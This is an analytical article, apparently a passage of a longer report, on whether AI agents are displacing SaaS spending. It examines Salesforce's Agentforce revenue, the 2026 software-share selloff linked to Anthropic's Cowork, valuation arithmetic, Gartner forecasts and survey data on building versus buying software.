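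Faisal credits the news site Semafor with noticing the missing figure, and repeats its remark that companies usually stop disclosing a number when it no longer supports their story. Another possible explanation is that Salesforce now includes agents in many of the licences its customers already buy. If a seat with an agent costs $200 a month, any split of that price between the seat and the agent is partly arbitrary. Both explanations may be true. A collapse in sales is unlikely, since bookings of AI products grew by 180% over the year.

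Agentforce's sales support Mensch's forecast if "shift to AI" includes agents bought from a company's current vendor, but they weaken the idea that AI will replace that vendor, because Salesforce gets the money. In the quarter to October 2025, half of the bookings for Agentforce and Data 360, which brings a customer's data together, came from existing customers buying more.

In July 2026 Agentforce's $1.5 billion was still only about 3.5% of Salesforce's annualised subscription revenue, up from just over 1% a year earlier. Excluding Agentforce and Informatica, subscription revenue grew by perhaps 4% or 5% over that year, though this estimate is rough because recurring revenue and recognised revenue are different measures and the definition changed. That growth suggests customers were not swapping seats for agents on a large scale, because the rest of the business should then have shrunk.

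Measuring the shift by product names gives a very different answer. Salesforce (2026) divided its reported revenue into Agentforce Apps and a second category containing Data 360, its platform and everything else. It put ordinary sales and customer-service software in the first category on the grounds that Agentforce is "deeply embedded across every application". Dina (2026) reported in *Salesforce drops ‘Agentforce’ from product names* that the company removed the word Agentforce from the names of top products in September, and that one of them became Sales Cloud again. A salesperson could have kept using the same screens while her employer's payments moved into an AI category and the program lost its AI name.

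### Fin, Cresta and Braze

Salesforce has also been buying companies that sell this kind of automation. It completed its $3.6 billion purchase of Fin, a customer-service start-up, during the quarter. It then agreed to pay $2.7 billion for Cresta, which also automates customer service, and about $5.6 billion for Braze, which makes marketing software. The three deals total about $11.9 billion, slightly more than Salesforce's revenue for the quarter.

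Agents threaten seats most directly in customer service. Suppose a retailer has 500 service employees, each with a $100-a-month seat, so it pays Salesforce $600,000 a year. If an agent settles half of the inquiries and the retailer halves its team, Salesforce loses $300,000 a year. Charging 75 cents for each inquiry the agent settles would make up the loss at 400,000 inquiries a year, but only if the retailer buys the agent from Salesforce. Before the acquisition, Fin could have collected those charges while Salesforce lost the seats.

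Buying Fin and Cresta therefore adds products and removes two competitors for this money. The defence is expensive, because recovering the $6.3 billion would take ten years of revenue from 2,100 such retailers at $300,000 a year each, before any costs. Salesforce presumably expects to sell the agents to many companies that would otherwise never have reduced their seats.

Braze is used differently, for marketing. When an agent that settles complaints identifies annoyed customers, Braze can stop sending them offers for a while. Selling both products gives Salesforce a better reason to keep a customer's records in one place.

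### ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot

Salesforce is also letting outside AI products work on its customers' data. On 2 December it announced ChatGPTforce, which connects ChatGPT to the CRM system. It already had similar links to Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.

A salesperson on her way to a meeting can ask ChatGPT aloud what a customer bought last year and whether any complaints are open. Salesforce sends ChatGPT only the records she is allowed to see, and ChatGPT turns them into a short answer. After the meeting she can tell ChatGPT to move the deal to the next stage in Salesforce. Desiree Motamedi, Salesforce's chief product marketing officer, said the permissions, workflows and controls that companies have already set up "carry through". The salesperson may go all day without opening Salesforce itself, as may someone who uses Workday's agents inside Claude.

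Salesforce CEO Benioff said in August that outside agents' use of the company's applications had risen sixfold (Millward, 2026, *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says ‘Apps Are Not Dying’*). The figure counts requests made through command-line tools and the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. "We're told agents accessing our system would kill apps," he said, and cited the increase as evidence of the opposite.

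The increase shows that agents need Salesforce's data, but it may not bring in more revenue. An agent preparing for one meeting might make 50 requests where a salesperson would have opened three screens. If the salesperson then gives up her seat, revenue falls even though usage rises. Whether the increase helps Salesforce depends on what it charges.

### Charging for seats, agents and access

Besides the fixed-price deal that Kahn described, Salesforce sells more expensive editions of its sales and service products that include agents. Bookings of these editions more than doubled from the quarter ending in April to the quarter ending in July.

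These editions let Salesforce keep charging by the seat even if customers need fewer seats. If a customer moves from 1,000 seats at $150 to 750 seats at $200, it still pays $150,000 a month. Benioff called seats "durable" in December, and he could be right about seat revenue even if the number of users falls. But employers may refuse the higher price if their employees work mostly in ChatGPT and have little use for Salesforce's own agents.

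Payment by use avoids this problem, because an agent that handles twice as many inquiries brings in more revenue without anybody needing a seat. Salesforce takes this model seriously enough to have a chief consumption officer, Connor Marsden. He took part in a September investor session on making money from AI, which Sina covered in *Salesforce讨论人工智能货币化、产品势头和平台集成会议全文！（深度解读）* (2026). But payment by use makes revenue depend on how busy customers are, so a retailer that gets half as many complaints pays half as much.

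Salesforce could also charge other companies' agents for access to the data. It counts a product called Headless 360 in Agentforce's recurring revenue, and headless software lets other programs use its functions without a screen. Salesforce therefore seems to earn something from this kind of access already, though its August release gives no separate amount.

An access charge could add substantially to a vendor's income if its customers buy agents elsewhere. At SaaStr's 15-to-1 ratio of spending on agents to spending on CRM licences, a firm that spends $10,000 on Salesforce licences would spend $150,000 on agents. If all those agents came from other suppliers, an access charge of 5% of that spending would earn Salesforce $7,500 and raise its income from the firm by 75%.

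A 50% charge would bring in $75,000 a year, but the firm would soon start looking for a way to leave. SaaStr estimated that rebuilding everything elsewhere would cost more than $200,000, which is about three years of charges. AI is also making it cheaper to move data and rewrite connections, which lowers the most Salesforce can charge without driving customers away. High access charges would give customers another reason to copy their records into a data store they control, as Klarna did.

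### Who earns from the work

Several people who run large technology companies expect the established vendors to do well. Benioff says the most advanced AI models depend on CRM software rather than remove the need for it. Matt Garman of Amazon said the big providers had an advantage, provided they kept innovating. Ali Ghodsi of Databricks, like Mensch, expects systems of record to stay. Kelly (2026) reports in *‘It’s going to make software so much better’* that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, joined Benioff in dismissing predictions of the industry's collapse at Salesforce's conference in September.

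All four have something to sell, but Benioff needs customers to keep buying from Salesforce, while Nvidia's chips can run a Salesforce agent or a competitor's. Huang's optimism about software is therefore less self-serving on this point, although it is weak evidence about which company will get the money.

Sonnenfeld, Tian and Henriques (2026) make the fullest argument for Salesforce in their Fortune commentary, *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*. They argue that AI models are becoming interchangeable and that data is now the scarce resource. An agent closing a sale has to look up the customer, record what was said and store the contract, and it needs years of history to make sense of any of this. For most large companies, they write, that history is already in Salesforce, and nobody would want to move it into a language model.

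They are right about the language model, but few people propose using one that way. Klarna moved its records to another database, and Sanofi is putting its data in Snowflake. The realistic threat to Salesforce is another database that agents can read just as easily. A company can copy its data into one while it still subscribes to Salesforce.

Their figure for Salesforce's data, more than 216 trillion customer records processed in a year, is also less convincing than it looks. Data 360 took in 104 trillion records in the quarter to July, but 82 trillion of them, nearly four-fifths, came through Zero Copy, a feature for using data that customers keep in an outside store without copying it into Salesforce. A count in trillions doesn't measure the contacts, deals and complaints in the CRM system itself, which are far fewer and probably worth much more.

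Cheap AI models can help or hurt Salesforce. If many suppliers offer equally good models, none of them can charge much, and more of the customer's budget may be left for Salesforce. But cheap models also let Atonom's head of finance build a replacement for the company's CRM, and let a start-up sell service agents for less than Salesforce does. Customers may therefore keep what they save on models instead of spending it on Salesforce.

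Sonnenfeld, Tian and Henriques also reject the view that Salesforce will become a passive database that agents occasionally query, because they say agents can't work without its data. This shows that customers will keep paying Salesforce something, but not how much. House sales depend on the land registry's authoritative record of ownership, for example, but the estate agent usually earns far more from a sale than the registry does.

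Salesforce is in a stronger position than a registry because it can set its own fees and compete for the agent's work. It can also offer a customer one supplier to hold responsible when an agent sends the wrong contract. But it has to win that work against Anthropic, OpenAI and many start-ups, and its purchases of Fin and Cresta suggest that its management doesn't think holding the data guarantees success.

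The most useful figure would be the share of Salesforce customers' spending on sales and service agents that goes to Salesforce. Agentforce's $1.5 billion would be 15% of the total if they spend $10 billion a year on such agents, but half if they spend $3 billion. Salesforce has decided to stop publishing Agentforce's revenue, so even the $1.5 billion figure can't be updated.

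## Software share prices in 2026

Salesforce's share price depends more on what investors think customers will buy many years from now than on the purchases and commitments recorded in its accounts. Investors changed their minds about those future sales several times in 2026. Mensch gave his forecast two weeks after a sell-off in software shares that many reports blamed on a new product from Anthropic.

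### Cowork and its plug-ins

The product was Cowork, an agent that Anthropic launched on 12 January. Programmers had been using Claude Code for other office work, so Anthropic made a simpler version for everyone. The user gives Claude access to a folder on her computer, and Claude can then read, change and create files there (Anthropic, *Cowork*, 2026). If she puts 40 screenshots of receipts in the folder and asks for a list of expenses, Claude plans the steps, reads the amounts and makes a spreadsheet.

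On 30 January Anthropic added plug-ins to Cowork that prepare it for a particular job. Each plug-in is a set of files with instructions, commands and links to other programs. Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* lists the first 11, which cover areas including sales, finance, legal work and customer support. The sales plug-in can connect Claude to a company's CRM system and teach it how the company sells. A salesperson can then type a command to get a briefing on a customer before a call.

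The company still needs its CRM system, because Claude looks up the customer there. None of the 11 plug-ins keeps a ledger or runs payroll. At first, users could save the plug-ins only on their own computers, so an IT department had no easy way to manage them across a company.

### Why investors sold

Anthropic had presented the plug-ins as a fairly minor update, according to *Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* (Nolan, 2026). But on 3 February, a selloff of technology shares cut the companies' market value by $300 billion, Fortune (2026) reported.

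Investors were reacting mainly to where Anthropic seemed to be heading. It was now offering to do office work for software vendors' customers. The Star's *US software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026) likened this strategy to Amazon's, which began with books and used its position there to enter retail, cloud computing and logistics. Investors who expected something similar in software had reason to lower their forecasts of vendors' profits, even if no customers had cancelled.

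Another reason, according to Fortune, was an earnings call on which the heads of the data-analysis company Palantir argued that AI was now so good at writing and managing enterprise software that many SaaS companies could become irrelevant. Mensch made a similar claim two weeks later, and Palantir also profits if customers believe it.

Mark Murphy, who covers software companies for J.P. Morgan, called it "an illogical leap" to conclude from such tools that every company would write and maintain its own replacements. Gartner also thought predictions of the death of SaaS were premature. Scott White of Anthropic said in the WSJ's *Anthropic Pushes Claude Deeper Into Knowledge Work* (2026) that it was an overreach to tie share prices to any single product release. Murphy was right about the plug-ins, but a vendor's shares can fall a long way without every customer leaving if investors expect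 slower growth.

The dates support White's point. The iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF (IGV), a fund that holds shares in North American software companies, started the year at about $105.70. Martin (2026), in *Options Traders Are Buying the Dip on This Software ETF*, reports that it lost 14.5% in January, its worst month since October 2008, and that poor reactions to Microsoft's results added to the fall. On 11 February it traded at $82.67, so about two-thirds of the fall had happened by the end of January, before the first trading day after the plug-ins came out. Anthropic may still have contributed to January's losses, because Semafor's *Claude’s new AI agent pushes down software stocks* (2026) linked Cowork itself to falling prices in mid-January.

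### The day Mensch spoke

By midday on 17 February, IGV was down nearly 25% for the year, according to *Software Stocks Drop, Silver Plunges 6% To $72* (Cingari, 2026). Mensch spoke to CNBC the next day, and the fund rose 1.3%, according to The Edge Singapore. OODA Loop mentions the drop of more than 20% in the same paragraph as his remark, but the drop came first. On 27 February the fund closed at $81.57, slightly above its level on the day before he spoke, according to Stock Analysis' *iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF (IGV)*.

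The remark may still have had an effect, since the fund might have risen 1.5% without it. Economists try to isolate such effects with an event study, which compares a share's actual return with the return expected given how the market moved. If a share usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market and the market falls 1%, its expected return is −1.2%. If it actually falls 6%, the remaining −4.8% is its abnormal return.

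*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) applies this method to three dates with news about AI agents: 27 January, 24 February and 5 March. The clearest reaction came on 24 February, when trading in eight older service vendors was about double its normal volume. Trading also roughly doubled in the comparison group of seven software and infrastructure firms, so investors may have been trading the whole sector that day rather than picking out the vendors most at risk.

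*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) measures share returns from the day a major AI model is released to five trading days later. The shares most exposed to AI did 1.7 percentage points better than the least exposed, or 0.9 points after the researchers adjusted for other common influences on returns. The plug-ins were not a new model, and the gap does not show whether software shares fell, but it suggests that AI announcements usually move prices by a point or two. The S&P 500 software and services index fell nearly 13% in early February, according to a Reuters report in The Star, so the slide was more than an ordinary reaction to a release.

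### From the April low to December

IGV kept falling in the spring. On 9 April it closed at its lowest level since November 2023, and a separate index of SaaS companies was down almost 40% for the year, according to Bloomberg's *Software Slumps Anew With Growth Hopes ‘Dashed on the Rocks’* (2026). The fund's low for the year was $74.62, according to iShares, and probably came within days of that close. By 27 May it had recovered to $93.04, according to Pensions & Investments' *IGV*, and it kept rising into October.

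| Date in 2026 | Value of one IGV share | Change since the start of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | About $90.40 | −14.5% |
| 17 February, midday | About $79.50 | Nearly −25% |
| 18 February | About $80 | More than −20% |
| 27 February | $81.57 | −22.8% |
| 9 April | About $77 | More than −27% |
| Low, probably mid-April | $74.62 | −29.4% |
| 27 May | $93.04 | −12.0% |
| 12 October | $111.31 | +5.3% |
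| 16 November | $99.05 | −6.3% |
| 17 November | $95.75 | −9.4% |
| 25 November | About $95.10 | −10.1% |
| 2 December | $100.47 | About −5% |

*US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade* (Sunil, 2026) reported on 6 October that the S&P 500 software and services index was at its highest since November 2025. Six weeks later, news reports described heavy losses for the year. Both were right, because IGV's closing price fell 14% between 12 October and 17 November.

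The size of the recovery also depends on the starting date. Ehsan (2026), in *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April*, calculates a gain of 41% from 13 April to 12 October, but a CNBC presenter said on the same day that software shares had risen by over 50%. An investor would have gained about 50% by buying IGV at its lowest point and selling at its October high. Someone who had bought a year earlier was still down 0.7%.

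In late October ServiceNow gave a cautious forecast and its shares fell 19%. On 17 November Salesforce fell 9.45% in a day, though it had published no new results. Baystreet.ca's *What Software Stocks Like CRM, INTU, and NOW Plunged* attributes the fall to fear of Anthropic, which was about to go public and whose tools help people copy software. AktienCheck's *Salesforce Aktie* (2026) relays two other explanations. A series of prominent technology failures had made investors worry that attackers could use AI against software companies, and fund managers were selling software shares to free up money for Anthropic's listing, which they could do without thinking any less of Salesforce.

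Before Salesforce published its results on 2 December, the analyst Gil Luria told MarketWatch (*Salesforce earnings will give a status check*, 2026) that beating expectations even modestly should be enough to lift its shares. The results did beat expectations, but the company's forecast for the next quarter disappointed investors and the shares fell about 10% after hours. In *Salesforce Beat Earnings but Is Down 10% and Nearly 28% This Year*, Jadeja (2026) asks what the market is missing. The fund's value of $100.47 dates from earlier that day, so it does not include the fall.

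### How a growing company can lose a third of its value

A share gives its owner a claim on the company's future profits. Investors value a later profit less than an immediate one. At a discount rate of 10%, for example, a profit of $1.10 next year is worth $1 today. If next year's profit per share is *C*, the discount rate is *r* and profit grows at a steady rate *g*, all future profits per share are worth *C* / (*r* − *g*) today.

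Suppose a software vendor will earn $5 a share next year and can pay all of it to shareholders. Investors expect profit to grow by 5% a year for good. With a discount rate of 10%, the share is worth

5 / (0.10 − 0.05) = $100.

Only $21 of this comes from the first five years. The other $79 comes from later profits.

Now investors decide that agents will reduce the number of seats customers need, slowing the vendor's growth to 1.5% a year after the fifth year. The first five years of profits are still worth $21, but the later profits are now worth only $45. The share price falls by about a third, to $66, even though investors still expect profit to grow every year. If profit margins stay the same, revenue also grows every year, and investors can't check the new forecast against the vendor's accounts for five years.

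In the original forecast, profits more than ten years away make up 63% of the share's value. Peterson (2026) makes a similar calculation for OpenAI and Anthropic in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* and attributes about three-quarters of their value to profits after the tenth year. Small changes in expected long-term profits therefore move the prices of AI companies even more than those of software companies.

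ServiceNow's shares had fallen 42.8% since the start of the year by 20 November, although its revenue had grown 20.5% in the latest quarter.

### What the prices reveal about investors

The imaginary vendor's price could also have dropped to $66 for other reasons. Investors might think there is a 43% chance that AI will replace its products completely after five years, leaving it no profit, and a 57% chance that nothing will change. Or they might keep their old profit forecast but want a return of 12.5% instead of 10% because the future has become harder to predict, which would bring the price to about $67. Someone who sees only the price can't tell which explanation is correct.

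The recovery is easier to interpret because analysts publish their profit forecasts. According to Sunil, between the end of March and early October they raised their forecast for the software sector's 2026 profit growth from 13.8% to 20.6%, which increased expected profit by about 6%. IGV rose 41% over roughly the same period, so investors were paying about a third more for each dollar of expected profit. This supports Ehsan's view that the rally came mostly from higher valuations, which he warns a single season of weak forecasts could undo. He wrote this about two weeks before ServiceNow's forecast came out.

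AI's replacement of enterprise software can't have tracked these share prices, because large customers switch too slowly to have left their vendors by April and returned by October. Salesforce's sales kept growing throughout.

IGV is also a poor measure of SaaS, because only about half of its money is in application software. Most of the rest is in systems software, a category that includes Microsoft and the large cybersecurity companies. Several cybersecurity companies' shares more than doubled in 2026 as customers spent more on protection against AI-assisted attacks. If half of a fund loses 30% and the other half gains 30%, the fund's price doesn't move, even though investors have become much more pessimistic about half of its companies.

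Even a perfect index of SaaS vendors would not show whether Mensch's forecast was coming true, because share prices depend on which companies investors expect to profit. If customers replaced their software with AI agents bought from the same vendors, those vendors' shares might well rise.

The prices do show how unsure investors are. In mid-November, 56 analysts' target prices for Salesforce ranged from $165 to $475. Rebecca Wettemann, who runs the research firm Valoir, told Sunil that the feared collapse "didn't happen anywhere near as fast" as some people on Wall Street had expected. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management thinks the real test may come in the second half of 2027, when new data centres could make AI coding a bigger threat to the older vendors.

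## How much software spending has moved

The research firm Gartner estimates what companies are buying now, whereas share prices reflect what investors expect them to buy in future. Its estimates rely heavily on the sales of more than 1,000 vendors and show no fall in software spending. *IT spend will breach $7trn for the first time in 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reports Gartner's October forecast that worldwide software spending will be $1,464 billion in 2026, up 15.2% from 2025, and $1,679 billion in 2027, up another 14.6%.

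The sell-off in software shares barely changed these numbers. In October 2025, Gartner (2025) expected software spending of $1,433 billion in 2026. Gartner (2026) lowered its software forecast on 3 February 2026, the day technology shares lost $300 billion, but by October the figure for 2026 was 2% higher than a year earlier. Higher prices may explain part of the increase, because vendors charge more for software that companies already own after adding AI features to it.

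Total software spending can grow even if Mensch's forecast is right, because Gartner counts AI models as software. *AI model spending to boost European IT spend* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Gartner expects models to be Europe's fastest-growing software market in 2027, up 50%. If the bottling plant cancelled its subscription to purchasing software and spent the same amount on a model, total software spending would not change. If its staff wrote a replacement instead, most of the cost would be wages, and software spending would fall.

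The total also covers much more than SaaS. Gartner expects 38% of European organisations' software spending in 2027 to go to infrastructure software, such as databases and operating systems. If the same share applied worldwide in 2026, applications would account for about $900 billion, only part of which would be SaaS.

### AI inside existing products

Gartner publishes a separate forecast for AI spending, most recently in November. IT之家's *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026) reprints the forecast table. The version below combines three small categories under "platforms and data" and adds total software spending for comparison.

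| Category | 2026 | 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI software | $458 billion | $649 billion | 42% |
| AI agents and assistants | $30 billion | $67 billion | 123% |
| Generative AI models | $28 billion | $51 billion | 82% |
| AI cybersecurity | $51 billion | $86 billion | 69% |
| AI platforms and data | $39 billion | $53 billion | 36% |
| AI services | $576 billion | $746 billion | 30% |
| AI infrastructure | $1,563 billion | $2,397 billion | 53% |
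| All AI | $2,746 billion | $4,050 billion | 47% |
| All software, with or without AI | $1,464 billion | $1,679 billion | 15% |

Total AI spending is already much larger than software spending, but more than half of it pays for infrastructure such as servers, so this doesn't mean AI has overtaken software.

The "AI software" row includes AI sold inside existing products. Gartner attributes part of the increase in software spending to vendors adding AI to what they already sell. If a CRM vendor adds an assistant, at least some of the subscription moves into this row, although the customer still pays the same vendor. In January, Gartner (2026) predicted that companies would most often get AI from "their incumbent software provider" in 2026.

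Gartner does not specify in its releases how much of such a product's price it counts as AI spending. Suppose the vendor of the plant's purchasing program adds an AI assistant and raises the bill from €144,000 to €158,400. Gartner could count only the increase, which is 9% of the new bill, or the whole bill.

Estimates of AI software spending can vary widely depending on which products are counted. Gartner (2026) put spending in 2025 at $283 billion in its May forecast. BCG's *AI and the Future of Software* (2026) cites figures from the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures that total $19 billion for generative AI applications in the same year. Menlo's figures also suggest that start-ups took more than half of the money in each of three categories, whereas Gartner expected established vendors to make most sales. Both may be right about the products they count. Gartner's categories also change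 between forecasts. In May it had no separate row for agents and put spending on models in 2026 at $33 billion, $5 billion more than in November.

Whether Mensch's forecast has almost come true or hardly begun depends on which rows are counted. The software rows, from AI software down to platforms and data, add up to $606 billion in 2026 and $906 billion in 2027. If Gartner's software total includes all of this spending, AI's share of the total rises from 41% to 54%, and spending on software without AI falls by 10%. Without cybersecurity, which may include services, AI's share rises from 38% to 49%. But agents, assistants and models alone make up 4% of software spending in 2026 and 7% in 2027.

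An even looser measure would count every product that contains generative AI. Gartner (2025) forecast in November 2025 that by 2026 the world would spend more on software with generative AI than on software without it.

### Teams that replaced a tool

Retool, which sells a platform for building internal applications, surveyed 817 of its customers and other builders in late 2025. McKeon (2026) reports in *The build vs. buy shift* that 35% of teams had replaced the functionality of at least one SaaS tool with something they built, and that 78% expected to build more in 2026.

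People who use a product like Retool are more likely than others to have replaced a subscription, so the share among all companies is probably lower. But the survey is a year old and coding agents have improved since, so a new survey of the same people would probably show more replacements.

Retool's press release headline changed "35% of teams" into "35% of enterprises". A large company may have 50 teams, and one of them could have replaced a form builder while the other 49 changed nothing. Replacing a tool's functionality also doesn't always save money. If the sales team builds its own dashboard but the finance team still needs the old reporting product, the company may keep paying the full subscription.

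Nor is 35% of teams the same as 35% of spending. Suppose every team rents 100 equally priced tools, and 35% of the teams replace one each. The share of spending that moves is

0.35 × 1/100 = 0.35%.

If each of those teams replaced ten tools, 3.5% of the spending would move. Even if they cancelled every subscription, only 35% would move, well short of half. The tools they replaced may also have been cheaper than average. Workflow automations and internal administration tools topped Retool's list of products at risk, at 35% and 33%, compared with 25% for CRM systems.

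Some replacements are hard to count because the IT department doesn't know about them. In Retool's survey, 60% of respondents had built something outside IT oversight in the past year. An IT director answering for the whole company might therefore report fewer replacements than individual teams do.

According to *The Build-vs-Buy Shift* (Ellison, 2026), a machine-written news summary, the consulting firm McKinsey reported that 32% of organisations had decided against buying off-the-shelf software and used coding agents to build their own instead. This probably means that they did so at least once, since hardly any company has stopped buying software altogether.

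McKinsey's figure may reflect missed sales, which renewal rates don't measure. If a company builds its first planning tool instead of buying one, a vendor may miss a new sale, but no vendor loses an existing customer. Software companies could therefore keep nearly all their customers and still grow more slowly.

### Buying agents and building them

In a survey for *Agent Supplier or Featureware* (2026), the research firm IDC found in April 2026 that 74% of organisations with at least 500 employees had deployed at least one AI agent. The organisations expected to use 62 types of agent by 2027, up from 24 in March 2026.

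IDC divides agents into four kinds:

- agents that come inside an application
- agents that customers set up with a vendor's visual tools
- separate products from other suppliers
- agents that a company's own developers build

The number of agents is growing fastest in the two groups supplied by application vendors or built with their tools, and slowest among custom-built agents. IDC explains that coordinating a custom-built agent's work is harder and takes more in-house skill.

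This finding supports the view that existing vendors will sell much of the AI, but it measures the number of agents rather than spending. For example, a company might switch on 20 small agents in its personnel system at no extra charge and build one agent that handles all its insurance claims. The custom-built agent would make up less than 5% of the total but might account for most of the cost.

Custom-built agents are also different from Mensch's custom applications. If the bottling plant uses AI to write a purchasing program with fixed rules and an ordinary form, it has replaced a subscription without necessarily building an agent. IDC's conversations with heads of IT are more relevant to that case. These IT heads do not plan to write their own core accounting or personnel systems, but might build smaller applications for planning, managing pay or logistics. IDC thinks companies are gradually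 moving from buying software to building it where needs differ widely between companies and the law is fairly simple. Purchasing fits only partly, because companies have very different approval routes but must follow tax and audit rules.

Estimates of how many companies use AI agents depend heavily on what counts as an agent. Ellison cites a Gartner survey of heads of IT in which 17% of organisations had deployed agents, compared with IDC's 74%. Differences in date and company size may explain part of the gap. George Brocklehurst, a managing vice president at Gartner, told Channel Dive that about 70% of agents on the market were "agent-washing", meaning products sold as agents without the abilities the name implies. Companies that use these products may well tell surveys that they use agents.

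Companies also use AI they bought alongside AI they built themselves. chiefmartec (2026), a newsletter about marketing software, surveyed 208 marketing leaders in February about roughly 70 uses of AI. For many of these uses, respondents used AI in an existing subscription, a new AI product and a tool they had built at the same time. A marketing team might choose an audience in its existing email program, refine it with a new product, and analyse its own customer data with a custom agent.

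In this example, AI spending rises without replacing any software spending. The survey also found that companies were mostly adopting new AI products for creative tasks, such as writing copy, and still using established platforms for most coordinating work, such as sending new leads to the right salesperson. Seven marketing-software vendors, including Pega and SAS, sponsored the event where chiefmartec presented the full results. The sponsors would probably rather hear that companies need several kinds of product than that they can build everything themselves, though that is no reason to dismiss the findings.

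### Failed builds

Building software is more likely than buying it to leave a company with nothing usable. Ellison cites research by MIT NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which internally built AI systems succeeded about 33% of the time and purchased ones about 67%. This appears to be the same small study that produced the disputed claim that 95% of AI projects fail. Companies may build their hardest projects themselves because no vendor offers a suitable product, which would lower the success rate of internal projects even if their developers were as good as the vendors'.

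A low success rate matters less when each attempt is cheap. If the bottling plant spends €20,000 on each attempt to build a purchasing program and one in three succeeds, a working program costs €60,000 on average. That is less than half of the €144,000 the plant pays each year for seats. But it has to keep paying for those seats until an attempt succeeds, and the finance director might lose patience after three failures in a row.

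### How long half would take

Contracts limit how fast today's purchases can shift, even if every attempt succeeds. Suppose subscriptions run for three years and a third of the remaining spending comes up for renewal each year. If customers abandon a share *x* of the money at each renewal, the total shrinks by *x*/3 a year, and the share left after *n* years is

(1 − *x*/3)ⁿ.

| Share abandoned at each renewal | Gone after five years | Time until half is gone |
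|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 69 years |
| 10% | 16% | About 20 years |
| 30% | 41% | 6.6 years |
| 50% | 60% | 3.8 years |

ServiceNow's 97% renewal rate corresponds to the 3% row, assuming customers who renewed did not cut their spending. At that rate, Mensch's forecast would take decades to come true.

The formula also assumes that contracts come up for renewal at random, so some customers wait longer than three years. If every contract came up exactly once every three years, half the spending would be gone after three years at 50%, and after almost six at 30%. At 10% it would still take about 20 years.

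A constant *x* is the least realistic assumption. Companies may replace their easiest tools first and then slow down, or they may speed up as AI improves and other companies' successes encourage them. Suppose they cancel 5% of the spending up for renewal in the first year, 10% in the second, and five percentage points more each year after that. Only 16% of the original spending would be gone after four years, but the loss would reach half during the ninth. A small shift so far is therefore weak evidence against a forecast without a date.

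Because Mensch exempts systems of record, replacing half of SaaS spending would take longer. If those systems account for 30% of the spending, AI would have to replace 71% of the rest. That would take about 12 years if customers abandon 30% at each renewal, and about seven years if they abandon 50%.

Shorter contracts would have the opposite effect. Some large companies are already asking vendors for them. If customers had one-year contracts and abandoned 10% of their software at each renewal, half would be gone in 6.6 years instead of 20. But they might abandon less at each renewal, because few IT departments want to reconsider all their software every year.

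The calculation leaves out new subscriptions, so vendors' total sales could rise throughout the period.

### Forecasts with dates

Unlike Mensch, Gartner has put dates on its forecasts. In July 2026, it estimated that up to $234 billion of spending on enterprise applications would be exposed by 2030 to "agentic arbitrage", its term for agents carrying out tasks across several systems so that people need to open fewer programs (Gartner, 2026).

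Gartner says this will amount to roughly 20% of enterprise application SaaS spending by 2030. It is unclear whether the $234 billion is the amount exposed in 2030 alone, which would imply a total market of about $1.2 trillion that year, or a total for the years up to 2030, which would make the yearly amount much smaller. Either way, it is the most that could move, since Gartner wrote "up to" and "exposed".

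Mensch's "more than half" is a share of what companies were buying in early 2026, while Gartner's fifth is a share of a larger market in 2030, so the two can't be compared directly. Brocklehurst expects software spending to grow by roughly 12% through 2030. If that is a yearly rate and SaaS spending grows as fast, a fifth of the 2030 market equals about 31% of what companies spent on SaaS in 2026. That is closer to Mensch's forecast but still well short of half.

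Gartner also expects existing vendors to take some of this money from their own older products, and new companies to take the rest. Brocklehurst called the change "less an apocalypse and more of a metamorphosis". Channel Dive reports that most businesses do not plan to replace their CRM or central business systems with software they write themselves.

In an older forecast, from August 2025, Gartner (2025) projected a slower shift. In its best case, agentic AI could bring in about 30% of enterprise application revenue by 2035, up from 2% in 2025. If the share kept growing at the same rate, it would pass half in about 2037, although growth usually slows as a share gets larger. At Salesforce, the equivalent share was about 3.5% in July 2026, based on Agentforce's recurring revenue.

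Gartner's forecast counts only what software vendors earn. If a bottling plant writes its own purchasing program, its old vendor loses that revenue and no agent revenue replaces it in the count. Mensch could therefore be right about custom applications even if Gartner's 30% proves accurate.

Gartner analyst John-David Lovelock said in November that European organisations were mostly buying isolated agents, but would move towards systems that coordinate work across a whole company. He expected a modest effect on traditional software at first, then growing pressure. That would be consistent with companies abandoning a small share of their software at renewal at first, and a larger share each year.

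### Where AI companies' revenue comes from

AI companies are growing far faster than established software vendors. Mistral's annualised revenue grew twentyfold in a year, while ServiceNow's latest quarterly revenue rose 20.5% and Salesforce's rose 13%, including acquisitions. BCG estimates that Cursor, whose code editor Sanofi's developers use, earned about $1 billion in 2025 with around 300 employees.

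These growth rates are high partly because the companies started small. Gartner expects spending on models, agents and assistants to rise by $60 billion in 2027, compared with $215 billion for software as a whole. More importantly, spending on AI companies does not necessarily reduce spending on software vendors.

Much of the spending on AI applications could come from wages. BCG and Google estimated the possible market for these applications from the value of all the world's labour, which they put at $50 trillion to $60 trillion. They judged that agents could take on tasks worth $15 trillion to $20 trillion and that companies would spend 10% to 30% of that value on applications. This gives a market of about $3 trillion, twice what the world spends on software in 2026. BCG advises software companies on how to pursue this market, so it has a reason to make it look large. The estimate is also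 based on what agents could do and does not forecast sales.

Mensch used similar reasoning in June when he suggested that AI spending could reach $5 trillion within five years, a tenth of the world's wages. Even if all of 2026's software spending moved to AI, it would cover only 29% of that sum. The rest would have to come from elsewhere, such as savings from hiring fewer contractors or employees. Klarna, for example, saved far more on contractors by using its customer-service assistant than it did by leaving Salesforce.

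Software vendors are also customers of AI companies. If a manufacturer pays SAP €100,000 for an agent and SAP pays Mistral €20,000 of that for the model, Mistral's revenue rises, but the manufacturer's whole payment goes to SAP. Adding the two companies' sales would count the €20,000 twice. A vendor that buys coding agents for its own engineers also adds to AI companies' revenue, even if its customers never use AI.

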